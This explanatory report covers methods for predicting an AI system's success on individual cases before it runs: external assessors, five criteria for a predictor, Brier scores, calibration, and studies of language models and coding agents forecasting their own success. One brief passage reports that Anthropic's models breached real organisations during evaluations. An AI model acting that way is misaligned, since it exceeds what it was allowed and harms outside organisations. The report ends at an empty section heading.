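# Criteria for predicting an AI system's performance before deployment

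## What does it mean to predict an AI system's performance before deployment?

Predicting an AI system's performance before deployment means estimating how well it will do on new cases before people begin to rely on it. A hospital about to install a diagnostic program, for example, has results from past tests, but those tests did not include its next patient. People usually summarise such results as an average. In 2022 three researchers proposed a more detailed method, in which a separate model called an assessor learns from test results to estimate a system's chance of success on each new case. Five criteria help determine whether such a predictor is suitable: it should work before the system runs (anticipative), be separate from the system (standalone), address single cases (granular), need only what an outsider can observe (behavioural) and give a probability for every possible result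 (distributional).

### Systems, instances and scores

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that most AI evaluations follow. Developers build a system, such as an image classifier, a chatbot or the software that drives a car, and test it on a number of instances. An instance is a single case, such as one photograph, one question or one journey. Each instance yields a score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, though a score can also record the time taken or the quality of the output. The instances together make up the test set, and a standard test set that many developers share is called a benchmark. The developers then publish the average score, which is the success rate when every score is 0 or 1.

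An average score can hide large differences in performance between groups. Burnell and colleagues describe a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. An average also depends on which cases the test includes. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent that finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If 1,000 easy trials were added, with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it passed them all, its success rate would rise to 95% even though its ability to navigate had not changed.

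If the mix of future journeys resembles the mix in the test, a fleet operator can multiply the average failure rate by the number of journeys to predict the number of failures and budget for the losses. But a passenger about to set out on a particular road wants to know how likely the system is to fail on that road, which the average may not show.

### Six cars with one average

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that passenger's problem with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, each of which completes 62.5% of its journeys safely. It plots each car's failures against how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. Car A's success depends only on the bends, and car B's only on the fog. Predicting whether car C or D will succeed requires knowing both. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in either feature, and perhaps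 no pattern at all.

Suppose, as an invented example, that car A arrives safely with probability 1 / (1 + e^(w − 6.25)), where w measures how winding the road is, from 0 for a straight road to 10 for hairpins. This logistic (S-shaped) curve falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the road gets more winding, with a probability of 0.99 at w = 2 and 0.06 at w = 9. If journeys are spread evenly along the scale, the car arrives safely on about 62% of them. If its owner avoided the more winding half of the roads, it would arrive safely on 95% of the remaining journeys. A car that fails at random would still fail on about three journeys in eight, whichever roads its owner avoided. It therefore lacks the usable validity envelope that car A has, meaning a set of conditions in which one can reliably expect the car to perform well enough.

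Burnell and colleagues found the same contrast among real agents in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition whose tasks come from research on animal cognition. Two entrants, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates at fetching a reward in an open arena. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close. Sparklemotion's results looked erratic when plotted by reward size and distance, but it coped fairly well with rewards on its left and badly with rewards on its right. The researchers had classed the side the reward was on as irrelevant in advance. A system is therefore unpredictable only from certain features and by a certain kind of predictor, and cars E and F may be predictable from features that nobody has measured yet.

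### The assessor

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed to let machine learning find such patterns, and to supply every deployed system with an assessor of its own. They write the assessor as

R̂(r | π, μ)

which reads: the estimated probability of score r, given a system with profile π and an instance μ. The hat over the R marks an estimate. The profile π is whatever description of the system the assessor receives, from a bare name to its size and design. The instance μ is likewise a description, such as the fog and the bends, or the words of a question. If scores are 0 or 1, the assessor gives two probabilities that sum to 1, so that R̂(1 | car A, straight road in fog) = 0.97 implies a 0.03 chance of failure.

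The paper's title plays on the basic machine learning rule that you should never train a system on its test set, because having already seen the questions would inflate its score. The assessor trains on the test instances and the system's scores on them, but the system itself never trains on those instances, so the rule still holds.

Construction begins with records of system, instance and score. For two of the cars, an invented handful might look like this:

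| System | Windingness | Fog | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Car A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Car B | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Car B | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The builder sets some instances aside, along with all their records, and trains the assessor on the rest, adjusting it until its probabilities fit the recorded scores. The builder then compares the assessor's predictions with the scores on the instances set aside, because an assessor that had only memorised its training records would predict those perfectly but be useless on a new road. If the predictions fit well, the assessor is ready for new instances, such as car A at windingness 3 and fog 9. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, follows this procedure. Its baseline assessors are trained on language models' scores on one part of MMLU-Pro, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, then tested on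 the rest and on a different benchmark.

Few instances come with a ready measurement such as a fog reading, so builders must decide how to describe them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares three ways to describe questions put to language models. One assessor receives ratings of how much each question demands on 18 scales of ability and knowledge, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Another receives the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode how words are used. Both are random forests, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The third is a language model of modest size that reads the question as written.

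The profile π also needs a description, but a newly released system has no past records for an assessor to learn from. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) address this by running the new language model on a small reference set of instances and using its scores as its profile. A general assessor, already trained on results from many other models, then predicts the new model's performance on other instances.

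All of these methods depend on scores for single instances, which are scarce. Gundersen and Kjensmo found in 2018 that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. Burnell and colleagues cite this figure in calling for researchers to publish results instance by instance.

An assessor predicts whether a system's output will be good, rather than the output itself. For a self-driving car, it needs to predict only whether the passengers will arrive safely, not the route the car will steer. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is usually easier. The car's exact path depends on what pedestrians and other drivers do, and much of that is chance that no amount of data would remove, but most of these chance events don't affect whether the passengers arrive safely. Predicting only quality also leaves the system free to produce something nobody foresaw, which is often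 the reason for using it.

How predictable a system is doesn't depend only on how good it is. The same paper describes a program that must send each customer complaint to one of five departments, and considers a version that sends every complaint to department four. Its output is trivial to predict, but to predict whether that output is right, the assessor has to recognise which complaints belong in department four, which is part of the job the program has failed to learn. If a version always chooses a wrong department, the assessor can correctly predict failure every time.

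### Measuring a prediction

Since an assessor gives probabilities, one cannot simply mark its predictions right or wrong. The Brier score is the common measure. For each instance, take the predicted probability of success f, subtract the outcome o (1 or 0), square the difference, and average the squares over all N instances:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Suppose an assessor gives four journeys probabilities of success of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and the first two succeed while the others fail. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is 0.125. A lower average is better, and zero is perfect. An assessor who answered 0.5 every time would get 0.25.

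Squaring the error makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If a journey has a 70% chance of success, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 1 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. Even a perfect forecaster will average above zero when chance affects the outcome, so a Brier score means little without a simpler predictor's score on the same instances.

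Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose an assessor gives each of 100 instances a success probability of 0.8. If about 80 succeed, the assessor is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 succeed, it is overconfident. People who act on these probabilities need calibration, because otherwise someone who requires an 80% chance of success may accept instances that succeed only 60% of the time.

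Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. A predictor that gives 62.5% for every journey by all six cars is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but useless for choosing a road. A predictor that uses the curve gets a better (lower) Brier score. For the invented car A, its expected score is about 0.098, compared with about 0.235 for always giving the average.

### People, the system itself and external models

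The Brier score doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from, so we can use it to evaluate very different predictors. Zhou and colleagues group predictors by whether people, the system itself, or an external model makes the prediction.

People predict an AI system's performance whenever they decide that a question is not worth putting to a chatbot, but they are not especially good at it. Dreyfuss and Raux, whose experiments Zhou and colleagues summarise, asked ordinary participants to forecast whether an AI would succeed. The participants judged it as they would judge a person, losing trust after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusting it too much after one success on a hard question. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, against 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Answering "fifty-fifty" every time would also have scored 0.25. People's ratings of a question's difficulty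 do track the success of language models quite well, so the participants had a useful signal but drew the wrong conclusions from it.

The system can also estimate its own performance, which is called self-estimation. A language model writes text in small pieces and computes a probability for each candidate piece. These probabilities can indicate how sure the model is, and they can predict success very well if they are well calibrated. Calibration depends on how the developer trained the model. Zhou and colleagues point to evidence that calibration had been improving in language models until further training on human preferences significantly degraded it.

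An assessor is an external model that predicts another system's scores, and it can be far smaller than that system. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) describes a small assessor trained to estimate from the prompt whether a large language model would complete it correctly. Assessors can also be well calibrated. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes an assessor, built on 18 demand scales, that predicted the scores of 15 language models on new instances from familiar benchmarks. Its probabilities differed from the observed success rates by about one percentage point on average. Given one instance that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the assessor assigned the higher probability to the right one about 84% of the time. A predictor that only repeated each model's average could match the assessor's calibration,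 but it would do no better than chance at telling the two instances apart.

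## What are the five criteria, and what does each rule out?

The definitions below are reconstructed from the abstract of *Training on the Test Set*, by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, and from their later papers. In the abstract, they complain that evaluation produces aggregate figures, which lack detail and quantified uncertainty about how a particular system will behave on a new problem. Detail corresponds roughly to the granular criterion, and quantified uncertainty to the distributional one. The later papers are more explicit but use some terms inconsistently, especially "behavioural".

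The example for all five criteria is a hypothetical company that uses a language model to reformat dates in old spreadsheets, changing "3rd of March 1998" to "1998-03-03". Each cell is an instance, scored 1 if the model gets the date right and 0 if it doesn't. The company wants to know which cells the model will get wrong. Each criterion rules out a plausible predictor that meets the other four, so none of the five is redundant.

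### Anticipative

A predictor is anticipative if its prediction for an instance is final before the system starts work on that instance. An evaluator can check this by recording the prediction before starting the system. A predictor that cannot make a prediction until the system has produced an output is reactive.

Suppose the company trains a second model on old cells and the language model's versions of them, each marked right or wrong. This checker reads a cell together with the new version and gives the probability that the new version is correct. It is a separate program, it judges one cell at a time, it uses only what any customer can see, and it answers with a probability. But it has to wait for the language model to finish. Zhou and colleagues call reactive predictors of this kind validators, and give content filters as an example. They write an anticipative prediction as

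p̂(V | i, s, u)

where V is the score, i the instance, s the system and u the user. A validator estimates p̂(V | i, o, s, u), with the output o as an extra piece of evidence. The extra evidence usually makes its job easier.

The criterion also rules out a common safeguard, the traditional reject rule, which discards a model's answer when the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) points out that even with a well-calibrated model, this rule requires running the model to get the confidence figure.

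Only the instance being predicted has to be new. An anticipative predictor can use any number of earlier runs on other instances, and assessors depend on those runs.

### Standalone

A predictor is standalone if the system does none of the predicting. The test is to give the predictor all its inputs, switch the system off, and ask for the prediction. The checker in the last example passes because it can read a stored output after the system is off.

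Suppose the company asks the language model how likely it is to convert a given cell correctly, and the model outputs "85%" before attempting the conversion. This forecast is a probability, comes before the attempt, concerns a single cell and requires only a chat window. But the company can't get it without running the model.

This predictor may also fail to be anticipative, since the model has to run to produce its forecast. That depends on how strictly one reads "before the system is run". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes assessors that estimate the chance of success without executing the system at all, and by that standard a self-estimate fails both criteria. On the looser reading, forecasting and converting are separate jobs, so the two criteria stay distinct. The stricter reading is better for anyone who predicts early to avoid the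 cost of running the system.

Passing the test doesn't make a predictor independent in every way. A copy of the language model, retrained to make forecasts, would still work after the original was switched off, but it might share the original's blind spots. If the original reads "03/04/98" as an American date when the author was British, the copy could misread it too, and so confidently predict that the original will be right. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes an assessor as external and "ideally independent", which makes full independence a goal rather than a requirement.

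### Granular

A granular predictor can give different predictions for different instances of the same task. This criterion rules out any predictor that must give the same prediction for an easy cell, such as one that already reads "1998-03-03", and a hard one, such as "the Tuesday after Easter, '98". That includes a program that accepts cells one at a time but reports 73% for all of them.

A statistician's forecast of the total for the next 1,000 cells meets every criterion except this one. Suppose the language model converted 73% of cells correctly in past tests, and the statistician treats each new cell as an independent draw with the same chance. The expected total is 730, and the actual total has about a 95% chance of falling between 702 and 758. The calculation gives a probability for every total from 0 to 1,000, so the forecast is fully distributional. The statistician makes it before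 the work starts, without using the system, and relies only on past scores. But the forecast doesn't identify which cells, roughly 270 of them, will be wrong, so the company would have to check all 1,000 to find them.

Zhou and colleagues apply granularity to systems and users as well as instances. An accountant and a historian may want the same cell treated differently, and the historian may prefer to keep "about 1890" unchanged. A predictor that distinguishes between cells but not between users would predict the same chance of a satisfactory result for both people. The criterion as defined here requires only that predictions distinguish between instances, which is enough when everyone agrees on what counts as success.

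### Behavioural

Researchers use "behavioural" both for the evidence a predictor relies on and for the thing it predicts. Pacchiardi and colleagues use it for the evidence. They describe each language model only by "observational (or behavioural) features", because details such as the number of parameters or the make-up of the training data have no standard format and are unavailable for proprietary models. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) uses the word for what evaluators want to find out, defining evaluation as "measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems" and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use.

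The behavioural criterion can apply to the evidence a predictor uses or only to what it predicts. This report uses the stricter definition, which concerns evidence and rules out any predictor that needs to look inside the system. If the criterion concerned only what is predicted, almost every predictor in this field would meet it, since a score measures something the system did.

A predictor meets this criterion if a customer who can only submit instances and score the outputs could supply everything it needs. It can use the system's name, response times and past scores, but not its weights. It also can't use a parameter count, because the customer would have to rely on the developer's claim.

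For the spreadsheets, a predictor that fails only this test might be a separate model that estimates the probability of success before the language model runs. It would use the cell, a description of the language model's architecture, and a count of how often each date format appears in the language model's training data. The count could be very useful, since rare formats are a likely source of errors. But only the developer, or someone the developer had given access to this information, could operate such a predictor.

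By this definition, some of the assessors that the 2022 researchers later built are not behavioural. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained one to predict the success of four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, and its inputs included the versions' size and architecture. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues likewise represent systems by their size, number of parameters and other features. So either these researchers have the broader meaning in mind, or they treat outside observation as desirable but optional.

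The criterion is a minor restriction when an assessor serves a single system, because the system's size and architecture never vary and so can't help the assessor tell one instance from another. These features become useful when one assessor covers many systems and has to apply what it has learned from old systems to a new one.

### Distributional

A distributional predictor gives a probability for every score the system could receive. The test is to get the probability of each possible score and check that the probabilities sum to 1. When the only scores are 0 and 1, a single probability of success is enough.

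The predictor that fails here is a separate model that takes a cell as input and outputs "will succeed" or "will fail". Its builder probably chose a cut-off, such as 50%. A payroll department that needs 99% certainty and a historian who needs only 60% then get the same output for a cell with an 80% chance of success, although they should act differently on it. If the predictor gave the probability instead, each could apply their own cut-off.

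When scores are on a scale, even a precise prediction can fail the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a model that estimates household energy use. An assessor predicts the squared error of each estimate, and customers receive recommendations only where the predicted error is low. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assessor correctly predicts an average squared error of 4 for two households. The model is off by 2 units every time for one household. For the other, it is exactly right 96% of the time and off by 10 units otherwise. If an error of 2 is harmless and an error of 10 leads to bad advice, the two households need different treatment, but the assessor predicts the same average squared error for both.

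Not all researchers who work on assessors require this criterion. According to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, an assessor can either estimate the whole distribution of scores or map each system and instance to one value. *Beyond the high score* (2025) defines an assessor as a model that estimates how likely the different scores are, but then treats predicting a continuous score as a regression problem, judged by measures such as mean squared error. A regression model normally returns one value per case, so it could do well on that measure and still leave out the 4% chance of a large error.

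A single value also limits the user to one measure of error. The two households both have an average squared error of 4, but their average absolute errors are 2 and 0.4, so no formula can convert the first measure into the second. The user can calculate either measure from a full distribution. Converting single values can still be good enough in practice. In experiments on twenty prediction problems, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that training an assessor on one measure of error and converting its predictions to another sometimes worked better than training it directly on the second.

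### Where the criteria pull against each other

Some of the criteria support one another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that being standalone lets an assessor be anticipative, since it can work from the instance and a description of the system, without the output or the ability to run the system. A standalone assessor can still be reactive, though, like the checker that reads finished dates.

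The criteria conflict mainly over information. The anticipative criterion excludes the system's output, the standalone criterion excludes the system's own estimate, and the behavioural criterion excludes its internals. An ideal predictor can ignore evidence that doesn't help, so each exclusion can lower the best achievable accuracy but never raise it. The granular and distributional criteria require a more detailed answer from the evidence that remains.

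The GPT-3 assessor gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by predicting before the model runs. GPT-3's task was to put messy data into a standard format, much as in the spreadsheet example. Zhou and colleagues report that on the largest version, the model's self-estimates had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.125 for the assessor (lower is better). On the smallest version, the scores were 0.122 and 0.144. The assessor was modestly less accurate both times, even though its inputs included the models' size and architecture, but it could reject an instance without running GPT-3. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on what a run costs and how much harm a failed one does.

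Granular predictions are also harder to verify. Suppose the company has scores for 10,000 cells and the language model converted 90% of them correctly. If the cells are a random sample, the true rate is probably within 0.6 percentage points of 90%. If the company divides the same cells into 100 equal groups by format, the margin for a group with a 90% success rate grows to about 6 points. A good assessor reduces this problem by learning what the formats have in common, but can't remove it. A single conversion is either right or wrong, so the company can check a 90% prediction only by grouping it with others.

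Good probabilities for single cases also don't guarantee a good forecast for a batch. Zhou and colleagues note that one can derive aggregate predictions from predictions for single instances. This works well for averages, since the expected number of failures is the sum of the separate chances of failure, but the spread also depends on whether the failures are linked. Suppose each of 100 cells has a 1% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that all the cells come out right. If all 100 depend on whether the language model reads dates in the American order, there is a 99% chance that they all come out right and a 1% chance that they all come out wrong. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. A predictor could satisfy all five criteria and still not distinguish these situations, and the difference would matter a great deal to an insurer.

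### Requirements or choices

*Predictable AI*, a framework by Zhou and colleagues first released in October 2023, lists five aspects of any prediction problem: input features, anticipativeness, granularity, temporal scale (renamed "prediction horizon" in later versions) and hypotheticality. All three researchers who proposed the assessor in 2022 also worked on the framework. Only anticipativeness and granularity correspond directly to criteria in this report, and the framework treats both as settings to choose. A predictor can be anticipative or reactive, and it can work on single instances or batches.

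The other three criteria appear elsewhere in the framework. The standalone criterion falls under the separate question of who predicts, and the framework allows a system to predict its own performance. The behavioural criterion concerns the choice of input features. The framework allows a predictor to use the system's characteristics and even other systems' results, because if stronger systems fail on an instance, this one may fail too. The distributional criterion is the closest of the three to a requirement, because the framework's mathematics compares a predicted probability distribution with the observed score.

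Prediction horizon is how far ahead a prediction looks, and it complicates the idea of predicting "before" the system runs. Zhou and colleagues observe that one can treat a car journey as a single event or as a sequence of events. Suppose a predictor updates its estimate at every junction. Halfway through the journey, it is reactive about the part it has already seen and anticipative about the rest. It would fail the write-it-down test for the whole journey, but would still be useful to a passenger who can get out.

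Hypotheticality means the ability to make predictions about systems that don't exist yet. One of the framework's examples is a company that wants to estimate a large language model's benchmark scores before paying to train it, using the planned amount of computation, the quantity of text and the number of parameters. This is the right kind of forecast for deciding whether to spend the money, although it isn't behavioural, since the model hasn't yet done anything an outsider could observe, or granular, since it concerns average scores. Another example is a software firm that wants to know how many working hours an AI assistant will save over six months. The firm needs a total, so predictions for single programming tasks would help only as a step towards it.

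The five criteria suit situations where a system already exists and someone who may not have built it, or have access to its internals, must decide whether to give it a particular case. They are not requirements for predicting AI performance in general. The granular criterion is hard to give up, because a forecast that is the same for every case can't help anyone choose between cases. The anticipative criterion is essential when the system's actions are dangerous, as with a car, and less so when someone can discard a bad output before anyone uses it, as with a wrongly converted date. Probabilities matter most when the people relying on the prediction differ in how much risk they can accept. The importance of the standalone and behavioural criteria depends largely on who is asking. A developer may reasonably prefer self-estimates or internal data if they are more accurate, whereas an outside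 auditor needs a predictor that works without the developer's cooperation.

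## Why predict before the system runs, and from outside it?

A system's output and its own estimate of its chances are both useful evidence, so doing without them needs a good reason. Predicting before the system runs makes sense because a run costs money, can disclose private data and may have irreversible effects. The case for predicting from outside depends more on how well a system can estimate its own abilities, and on what happens when developers train it to report them.

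### Cost, privacy and actions that nobody can undo

Suppose a company uses a language model to convert dates in its spreadsheets. If the model gets a date wrong, a person has to convert it anyway, so a rule that rejects the model's answer only after the run makes the company pay for both. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou and colleagues put the 2022 price of the largest GPT-3 model at 6 cents per 750 words, so rejecting one short prompt before the run saved a fraction of a cent. Runs can now be much longer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps, and a single attempt could last about 15 minutes. A forecast can also help decide how much reasoning time to pay for. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues ask why anyone should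 give a model 100 seconds to reason if they can anticipate that 5 seconds would be enough.

The same paper gives privacy as a reason not to wait for the output. Suppose a clinic wants to summarise patient records with a model on another company's servers. A small predictor on the clinic's own computer could identify the records that the model would probably summarise badly, so the clinic would never send them. A checker that reads the finished summary can't prevent that disclosure, because the record has already been sent. But the clinic still discloses every record it does send, and the predictor doesn't protect privacy if it also runs on someone else's server.

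When a system acts directly on the world, harm is the strongest reason to predict early, because a checker can't recall an email or undo a car crash. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during evaluations. A forecast of task success could easily miss this kind of harm. An agent can complete its task and do damage along the way, so the predictor's score would have to measure safety as well.

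Irreversible harm is a reason to predict before a system's actions take effect, which can be after the system starts running. An agent usually acts as it runs, unless its builder makes it propose each action and wait for approval. A check on the proposal would then be reactive to what the agent has written but anticipative of the action's consequences.

### How a system estimates its own success

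The most direct way to get a language model's confidence is to use the probabilities it computes as it writes. Suppose it writes "1998-03-03" in three pieces, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product, 0.84, is the model's probability for the whole output. This is a reasonable estimate of success for dates, because only one string is correct. It works less well when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A model could put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but divide it between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each correct answer gets a low probability.

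One remedy is to sample several answers and check how much they agree. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) notes that the compute required grows with the number of samples and that the benefit often levels off on long tasks with many parts.

Both methods need at least one answer from the model, so they can't avoid a run. Asking the model to rate its own confidence can avoid one. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes two versions, in which the model gives its confidence from 0 to 100 either after reading a question, without answering it, or after answering. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", for predictions about factual questions. Kaddour and colleagues extend it to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which covers a whole sequence of edits, commands and tests. Researchers can also extract an estimate from the model's internal activations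 if they have access to them.

A model produces its stated confidence in the same way as any other text, so that confidence is not guaranteed to be well calibrated.

### An assessor against GPT-3's own confidence

*Reject Before You Run* tested how much accuracy a prediction loses when it is made before the system runs and from outside it. Zhou and colleagues used 119 reformatting ("data-wrangling") tasks, with data such as dates, names, phone numbers and units of measurement. Each prompt gave the model zero to ten worked examples, then a new item to convert. An output scored 1 if it matched the target exactly and 0 otherwise.

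The researchers gathered about 146,000 results from four versions of GPT-3 and 86,000 from 22 Google models called BIG-G. The models ranged from 2 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many results were for the same item, because different models had attempted it with different numbers of examples. The researchers put all the results for an item in either the training set or the test set, so that no test item appeared in the assessor's training data. That left about 194,000 results for training and 38,000 for testing.

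The assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees. It received 54 yes-or-no features for each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether the text contained a digit or began with a lower-case letter, rather than the text itself. A prompt with two worked examples has five pieces of text (two inputs, two outputs and the new input), which makes 270 features. The assessor also received the number of examples and a description of the model. The model's name or size alone was enough to improve its predictions considerably. Each prediction took fewer than 1,500 simple comparisons, far less computation than running GPT-3.

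For comparison, the researchers used the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own output. They measured both predictors with the Brier score and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher number to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a predictor can have a high AUROC and still be badly overconfident.

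On the test records for all four versions of GPT-3, self-estimation did slightly better than the assessor on both measures. Its AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.916 for the assessor, and its Brier score was 0.110, compared with 0.135. GPT-3 succeeded on about 55% of these records, so a predictor that always gave that average would have had a Brier score of about 0.25. The assessor therefore improved on that baseline by roughly four-fifths as much as GPT-3's own confidence did.

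Most of the remaining gap is probably fixable. The researchers split each Brier score into a loss from poor calibration and a loss from failing to separate successes from failures. Poor calibration added 0.024 to the assessor's score and 0.005 to GPT-3's, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. A builder could reduce that loss by adjusting the assessor's probabilities to match observed frequencies, as the researchers suggest.

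Stored probabilities were not available for the BIG-G models, so the only results there are the assessor's. Its AUROC was 0.894 for one family and 0.884 for the other. Some of its Brier scores are less impressive than they look. It scored 0.005 on a model that was right only 1.8% of the time, but always predicting failure would also have scored well.

On the GPT-3 records, the researchers then tried a reject rule that withheld any item with a predicted chance of success below 1%. It rejected 5,340 items, and GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them. This avoided 46% of all failures and raised the success rate on the remaining items from 55.2% to 69.2%. The rule also rejected 226 items that GPT-3 had answered correctly. The paper gives this as about 1.5% of all correct answers, although its own counts come to 1.6%.

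The rejected items succeeded 4.2% of the time, so the assessor was too pessimistic about them. The rule saves 5,340 runs and loses 226 correct answers. If a failed run wastes only the money spent on it, the rule is worthwhile only when a correct answer is worth less than the price of about 24 runs. When runs are cheap, a correct answer that saves someone a minute of typing could easily be worth more than that. The rule looks much better if wrong dates go unnoticed and cause trouble later. It rejects 21.7% of items but may save a smaller share of the computation, since small models fail more often and use less computation per run.

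This comparison was demanding for the assessor because GPT-3's confidence was unusually well calibrated on these tasks and an exact-match score suits token probabilities. But Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that on a wider range of tasks, assessors outperformed the models' own confidence. Schellaert and colleagues built those assessors in 2024 for more than 100 tasks from the large benchmark BIG-bench.

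### How well current models predict their own success

In more recent experiments, researchers ask the model for a forecast in words before it starts work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then tested them on the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at this, although the Claude models showed improvement.

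For this test the researchers had to switch off the hidden reasoning of reasoning models, because otherwise a model could have solved the whole task while it was supposed to be forecasting. Moran and Whiting (2026) found in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that when they asked reasoning models whether they could solve a mathematics problem, the models tried to solve it first. A forecast made that way may be accurate, but making it means running the system, which could take as much compute as doing the task.

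Barkan and colleagues also tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more cautious, and was no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost nothing.

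Coding agents face longer tasks and are no better at forecasting. Kaddour and colleagues took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial software changes. For each task, an agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work estimated the chance of success. It gave one estimate before the attempt, when it could read the existing code but not change or run it, and another after reviewing the finished change. In another version of the review, the prompt told the agent to look for bugs before estimating.

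| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The Brier scores for the early estimates were 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. A predictor that gave each model's average success rate for every task would have scored better, at about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. It couldn't have distinguished one task from another, but the agents barely could either.

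*Blind Spots* (October 2026) found similar results when it asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' forecasts fell less than their success rates.

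### Does seeing the output help?

Kaddour and colleagues found that, for all three models, a plain review of the finished work was slightly worse at telling successes from failures than the estimate made before the attempt. An ideal predictor wouldn't get worse by seeing the output. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but the examples suggest how extra evidence could mislead a reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewing agent saw plausible-looking code and gave 82%, but the code failed.

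Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered the estimates more on failures than on successes, which helps tell the two apart, though the sample was too small to be sure. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount, and a statistical correction fitted to past results worked better. The correction reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of similar predictions. The bug-focused review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for a plain review, on top of the cost of the run.

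Estimates made partway through a task were not much more useful. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of a software task. Only four separated success from failure significantly better at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the rest. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, a separate agent watched the work, and its confidence fell during 97% of Claude's attempts. It fell about as much whether the attempt was succeeding or failing. Confidence changed in different directions in the two studies, perhaps because one asked the working model and the other asked an observer, but more information did not reliably help in either.

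These findings don't count against every kind of reactive check. Kaddour and colleagues prevented the reviewers from running the code so that they couldn't see the test results. In ordinary use, being able to run tests is one of the main advantages of waiting. The spreadsheet company could use a short program to reject any output that isn't a real date. When such a test exists and catches bad outputs before they do harm, waiting is usually better. The case for early prediction is stronger when the only available check is another model's opinion.

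### Do systems know anything about themselves that outsiders don't?

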